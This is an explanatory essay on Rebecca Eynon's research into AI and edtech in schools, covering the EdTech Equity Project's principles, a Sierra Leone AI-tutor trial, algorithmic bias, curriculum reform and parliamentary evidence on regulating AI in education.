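The EdTech Equity Project's *Practical principles for stakeholders* asks designers to put educational values ahead of completion and game-like rewards, and to explain how a product works, including why it puts a pupil in a particular category. It also asks them to design for a range of pupils instead of an imaginary average one, and for real classrooms. One product, for example, needed a set amount of time each day, which the school timetable didn't allow. The team also wants designers to remove distractions so that teachers don't have to police them.

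This advice is sensible, but some of it would be expensive to follow. Small companies told Goddard and Bekirsky that even rewording a question could take a lot of work. Adapting a product to different classrooms would cost much more, and companies have little reason to do it unless schools ask.

In 2025 Eynon, Couceiro and Hakimi also responded to a call from the EdTech Evidence Board, which was set up to assess the evidence behind products for schools. In *Reconfiguring EdTech Evidence*, they argue that schools don't have good enough evidence to decide what to buy. They want better and more varied research, with more weight given to what teachers know. According to the project's principles, many existing evaluations have no control group, use a poor sample, or measure success with the product's own scores.

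The criticism of existing evaluations is fair, but it is less clear how a school should weigh teachers' knowledge against other evidence when the two disagree. Teachers in all three audit schools believed that Strobe Maths improved results, but the researchers were not persuaded. Any case for giving teachers' experience more weight needs to explain when it should be overruled.

### Does technology compensate for inequity?

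The EdTech Equity Project claims in its general principles that technology "very rarely compensates" for inequities between pupils and can often make them worse. A randomised trial of an AI tutor in Sierra Leone, published in 2026, partly tests this claim. Chance decided who got the tutor, so any large difference in results afterwards is probably due to the tutor.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that the trial enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. Teachers in half the classes were asked to use Google's Gemini tutor in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil above about 60% of the comparison group. The estimate is imprecise, and the published figures are consistent with a rise of anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.49. Google has an interest in the result, but it registered its plans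 in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable findings afterwards.

Stronger pupils gained most, so the tutor probably widened the gaps between pupils in the same class. But it also helped pupils in a poor country who might otherwise have had no tutor. Whether it compensated for inequity depends on whether one means inequity between classmates or between countries.

One trial in Sierra Leone can't settle what happens in English schools, but the team's claim is still probably too sweeping. A study of six schools can't show that something happens "very rarely", and technology can clearly help some disadvantaged pupils. The team's warning is reasonable, though, because technology won't close a gap if better-off or stronger pupils gain more from it. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in English schools, describes the effects of edtech as mixed, and as even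 smaller and less certain for disadvantaged pupils. Kempner, in *Harnessing the potential of EdTech*, a summary of the charity's latest review, concludes that edtech can narrow or widen the gap.

Trials are better than ethnography at showing whether a product raises results, because a researcher in a classroom can't see how the same pupils would have done without it. But averages can hide wide variation. According to VoxDev, a website about development economics, effects often differ enormously between classrooms, and some of the most reliable gains come from programmes with extra staff to keep pupils on task. Ethnographers can see why that might be, as they did when the teaching assistant sat down with the boy at Milborough. A trial could test the idea by giving some Strobe Maths classes an assistant and others none, then setting all the pupils a maths test unrelated to the platform.

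## What does Eynon argue about AI in education and its governance?

Eynon argues that people can still decide what AI in education becomes, so schools and governments need not prepare for it as if technology companies had already settled its future. Eynon developed much of this position before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and made AI a pressing issue for schools.

### Before ChatGPT

In 2020 Eynon and Ben Williamson, who researches digital technology and education at the University of Edinburgh, wrote the editorial *Historical threads, missing links, and future directions in AI in education*. It introduced a special issue of *Learning, Media and Technology* and presented no new data. Williamson and Eynon pointed out that academics had been building AI for teaching for decades, which is easy to forget when companies present the technology as brand new. They distinguished between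 AI as a technical tool, which people can test to see if it works, and AI as the product of particular businesses, governments and research groups. They argued that most accounts dealt with the tool and left out who was paying for it and what they hoped to gain.

Laura Hakimi, Eynon and Victoria Murphy then looked at the data these systems depend on, in *The ethics of using digital trace data in education* (2021). Digital traces are the records people leave when they use software, such as when a student logged in or how long they spent on a page. The three systematically searched the academic literature and grouped the ethical problems by theme. These included privacy, consent, who owns the data, whether the data and algorithms are sound enough to base decisions on, and who is accountable for those decisions.

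If software identifies a student as likely to fail, the university may have a duty to help, and storing the data securely isn't enough to meet it. Handling data properly is therefore different from using it for a good purpose, and this distinction matters especially in education. Hakimi and colleagues wanted researchers to pay more attention to purpose and to who gains from the data.

Eynon and Erin Young examined how different groups think about AI for lifelong learning in *Methodology, Legend, and Rhetoric* (2021). They interviewed 34 people from universities, companies and policy organisations, and analysed documents. They used the social construction of technology, a theory that groups give the same technology different meanings, which influence what gets built. They found that academics mostly treated AI as a methodology, a way of modelling how people learn. People in industry treated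 it more as a legend, a story about what products could do. Policymakers used it as rhetoric to explain why people needed to keep retraining.

Eynon and Young concluded that companies had the most power over what AI for learning would become. Their 34 interviews can show that these groups talked about AI differently, but are weaker evidence about which group had the most power. The interviews also predate ChatGPT. Companies could then call fairly simple software "AI" to help sell it, but that describes the industry less convincingly now that the technology can do much more.

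Eynon has also studied AI outside education. For *AI and the Arts* (2022), Anne Ploin, Eynon, Isis Hjorth and Michael Osborne interviewed artists who made work with machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. They concluded that the technology was changing how these artists worked, but that people still made the important creative decisions. But these artists had chosen to use it, so their experience may not be much help in understanding illustrators who lose commissions to image generators, most of which became widely available only after the report came out.

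### Why better data is not enough

Software can treat some groups of pupils worse than others, which researchers call algorithmic bias. Developers often try to fix it by collecting more representative data or changing the code. In a 2024 chapter, *Algorithmic bias and discrimination through digitalisation in education*, Eynon argued that these fixes are necessary but not enough, because bias also comes from what designers choose to measure, how schools use the results and existing inequalities. The team took the same socio-technical approach when it audited the maths platform.

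In a made-up example, two schools use the same software to find pupils who need help with reading, and 40 pupils in each school need it. At the first school, where most pupils grew up speaking English, the software finds 36 of the 40. At the second, where many pupils are still learning English, it finds only 20, because its developers trained it mostly on data from native speakers. After the developers collect better data, the software finds 36 pupils at both schools.

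By that measure the software is now fair. But the first school has enough teaching assistants to help all 36 pupils, while the second can help only 24. Better data has raised the number who get help at the second school from 20 to 24, and the other 12 pupils the software identified still get none. No further change to the code would help them, because the school needs more staff.

The technical correction was still worth making because four more children got help. Eynon's argument is most useful as a warning against stopping at technical fixes. It is less useful to a developer deciding when a product is good enough to sell, because no company can remove every inequality that affects how schools use its software.

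### What pupils should learn about AI

In November 2025 a government-commissioned review of England's school curriculum recommended more digital literacy at every stage of school. It also proposed replacing the GCSE in computer science, an exam that pupils usually take at 16, with a broader one in computing. In *Digital literacy on the curriculum is an opportunity*, Eynon (2025) welcomed these changes, partly because the project had found that some pupils lacked basic computer skills and some schools were unsure who should teach those skills.

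Eynon worried that schools might take a "reactive" approach and simply prepare pupils for whatever AI companies produce. People made AI, and their choices and values influenced it, so other people can change it. Eynon wanted a "proactive" approach based on criticality, inclusion and responsibility.

Criticality means understanding why a technology is the way it is, as well as how to use it. Pupils would learn to spot misinformation, for example, and to understand why people produce it and how it affects society. They might study how AI harms the environment, or why a few powerful companies in certain parts of the world benefit most from it. Eynon hoped that some pupils would change AI, by redesigning it or by refusing to use it.

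Eynon suggested design projects to promote inclusion. Pupils could use coding to explore bias in AI, or design something that their school or neighbourhood needs. Eynon wanted this kind of work throughout the computing curriculum, because pupils who don't choose the GCSE would otherwise miss it.

Schools are teaching pupils to check AI systems for mistakes and bias. Eynon's most important argument is that this risks shifting responsibility for these problems from the companies that build AI to the children who use it. The lessons might be useful, but they shouldn't replace regulation.

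This point is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on how often AI makes mistakes. Claims about what AI gets wrong go out of date quickly. David Monis-Weston, a former maths teacher who heads edtech at the non-profit Purposeful Ventures, told MPs in July 2026 that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had been bad at maths a year and a half earlier and were now exceptionally good at it (the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)).

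The proposals for lessons are harder to assess because Eynon doesn't offer evidence that studying the economics of AI changes how pupils use it, or say what schools should drop to make room. A teacher whose pupils can't yet attach a file to an email may reasonably want to teach that first. Eynon accepts that the curriculum "can only go so far" and that teachers and pupils will use it in different ways.

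Young people seem to want more help. Will Akrigg of the King's Trust, a youth charity, told the Education Committee that 53% of the 2,000 young people the charity had surveyed felt they had been left to figure out AI on their own. In June 2026, Oak National Academy, a public body that provides free lessons for schools in England, released digital literacy lessons made with the Raspberry Pi Foundation. They cover topics such as safety, data and using AI effectively. Eynon would probably want them to cover the companies behind AI too.

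### Evidence to Parliament

Eynon's team presented these arguments to the House of Commons Education Committee. In March 2025 the team had answered an earlier call for evidence about pupils with special educational needs. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *A response to the UK Parliament’s call for evidence* (2025), one of the team's main concerns was that some schools had much better digital infrastructure than others.

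The team's evidence to the committee's inquiry into AI and edtech, published by June 2026, was broader. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *New evidence submission* (2026), the team warned that technology could widen existing inequalities, that many products had limited evidence to support them, and that people paid too little attention to the values and biases built into them. They added that schools' equipment and teachers' freedom to make decisions affect how much people benefit from AI. They wanted the education community to decide how and why to use AI.

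Another witness's evidence supports the point about equipment. Josh Hillman of the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, told the Education Committee that around 45% of families with children lacked the devices, connection or skills to meet a minimum digital living standard.

Eynon appeared before the Education Committee on 8 September 2026, on a panel with another education researcher, a teachers' union official and a teacher training specialist, according to the committee's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education*. The next day, Tes reported in *Schools 'desperate' for clearer AI guidance* (2026) that the committee had heard that school leaders were struggling to respond to the rapid growth of AI. Later that month, the committee's chair, Helen Hayes, told Tes that schools urgently needed an AI framework.

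### Regulation and the market

The EdTech Equity Project team wants to reduce the power of big technology companies, although Google has funded some of Eynon's research. It calls for stronger regulation of large technology providers and clearer ways to hold all edtech companies accountable for the social and educational effects of their products. It also wants the market to reward products that match schools' priorities, even if others would be more profitable or easier to sell widely. The team believes schools should be free to decide that they don't want a technology at all.

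There is some evidence that current rules are too weak. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten widely used edtech platforms in the UK in late 2025, told the inquiry that the system doesn't reliably ensure products are safe, lawful or appropriate for children. The institute used its own framework, so other auditors might have reached different conclusions.

Evidence that AI features help pupils learn is also scarce. In September 2026, Apfel reported in *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* that the American non-profit EdReports had examined ten vendors and found that only one provided third-party evidence that its AI features improved results. Ten vendors are too few to represent the industry, but the finding fits the team's complaint about evidence in England.

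The market also seems to neglect some pupils. Neil Selwyn, an education researcher at Monash University in Australia, told the Education Committee that technology for special needs attracts little investment because it isn't very profitable. Selwyn was the most sceptical of the July witnesses on technology in schools, but John Roberts, Oak's interim chief executive, who is much more hopeful about AI, largely agreed with him on this. There is a good case for public money when a product is valuable but unprofitable.

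The proposal to hold companies responsible for educational effects is more difficult because, as the team's own audit showed, a product's effects depend heavily on the school. A regulator would struggle to separate the company's responsibility from the school's. Rules would probably work better if they covered things companies control, such as default settings, their use of data and the evidence for their advertising claims. The project's principles don't go into this much detail or say which body would enforce them.

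### The case for more AI in schools

In early 2026, Education Secretary Bridget Phillipson said AI could be the "biggest boost for education in the last 500 years", according to Computer Weekly's *MPs launch inquiry into use of tech in education*. The IET, a professional body for engineers, told the inquiry that people should use AI appropriately to support teaching and learning, and shouldn't see it as intimidating or harmful to learning. The witnesses in July argued for optimism about AI in more detail.

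Monis-Weston gave perhaps the best argument. When children get stuck on their homework, some have parents or friends who can explain it, but others have nobody to ask. A well-designed AI tool could help them. This argument is about fairness, which is also a concern in Eynon's work. If AI can help these children, then delaying its use would do the most harm to those with the least help at home.

Rose Luckin, an emerita professor at University College London who has worked on AI in education for over 30 years, argued that this hope has a basis in research. Luckin told the Education Committee that decades of studies show a well-designed AI tutor can help people learn, although the evidence for newer chatbot tutors is much weaker. An AI tutor also doesn't have to replace a person. Luckin described a small project in Manchester in which teaching assistants use one to support pupils.

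Roberts offered Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant that Oak launched in 2024, as an example of AI that doesn't depend on a company's commercial interests. Aila is free and draws on Oak's own curriculum materials, and about 60,000 teachers in England use it. In a later article, *AI needs to fit around how teachers work* (2026), Roberts wrote that Oak had put Aila on a separate "labs" website because it was experimental. This is fairly close to what Eynon's team recommends, although public bodies can also ignore teachers.

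All three had reservations. Luckin runs a consultancy that advises educators on AI, but said AI was not improving inclusion in the way she had long expected. Monis-Weston feared that schools unable to recruit specialist teachers might give disadvantaged pupils an AI tutor instead. Roberts helps run a government programme that is developing AI tutors with eight providers, and said some trials had found benefits for stronger pupils and others for weaker ones.

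### Facts and values

Some of the disagreement with Eynon is about facts. Oak's own evidence suggests that Aila saves the teachers who use it about three hours a week, whereas Eynon's team found that technology mostly rearranged teachers' work. Selwyn's research in Australia found that teachers put a lot of effort into adapting what AI tools gave them, which supports Eynon. Monis-Weston also saw no evidence that AI was making much difference to workload. Roberts told MPs that an independent trial of Aila would report later in 2026. A good trial can show whether Aila saves time, but it would also need to look at the lessons, because teachers who plan less may teach worse.

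They also differ about how much AI tutors can help disadvantaged pupils. Luckin and Roberts expect good design and careful introduction in schools to make a large difference. Eynon's team thinks technology rarely makes up for disadvantage. Both could be right if good tutors exist but most schools lack the staff and equipment to use them well. Monis-Weston warned that many early studies had counted only the pupils who used the tutors properly, which would make the tutors look more effective than they were.

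It is less clear what kind of evidence should decide the matter. Randomised trials such as the one in Sierra Leone can estimate what a particular tool did in a particular place, so Selwyn was too pessimistic when he told the Education Committee that it was almost impossible to isolate the effect of technology on learning. Eynon's team accepts a role for trials but doesn't want them to count for more than other evidence. Sandra Leaton Gray, an education researcher at University College London who also gave evidence to the inquiry, takes a similar view in *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession* (2026). She thinks England may have become very good at answering the wrong questions about what works in schools. The choice of evidence is partly a question of values, because someone has to decide that test scores are what matter before a trial can measure them.

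Eynon's and Luckin's values differ most clearly on who should decide the role of AI in education. Luckin told MPs that "we are facing a revolution, whether we like it or not", and wants schools to help pupils become better learners so that they can cope with it. Eynon rejects the idea that such a revolution is inevitable and wants teachers and pupils to have a say in whether it happens, and in what form.

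Roberts said that 93% of British pupils of GCSE and A-level age had used AI for schoolwork or revision. Luckin mentioned a survey of new university students in which only just over 60% had ever used it. Even the lower figure means that a school can't keep AI out of its pupils' lives, but it can decide whether to use AI in lessons, and individuals can refuse it. Peter Swallow, an MP on the committee, said that schools in Estonia, which has embraced AI in education, were having to accommodate students who didn't want to use it.

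People who agree on these points might still disagree about how long to wait before introducing AI tutors. Those who care most about pupils who need help now will want to offer a reasonably good tutor and improve it later. Eynon gives more weight to the long-term consequences, because once thousands of schools depend on a company's product, they may find it much harder to change.
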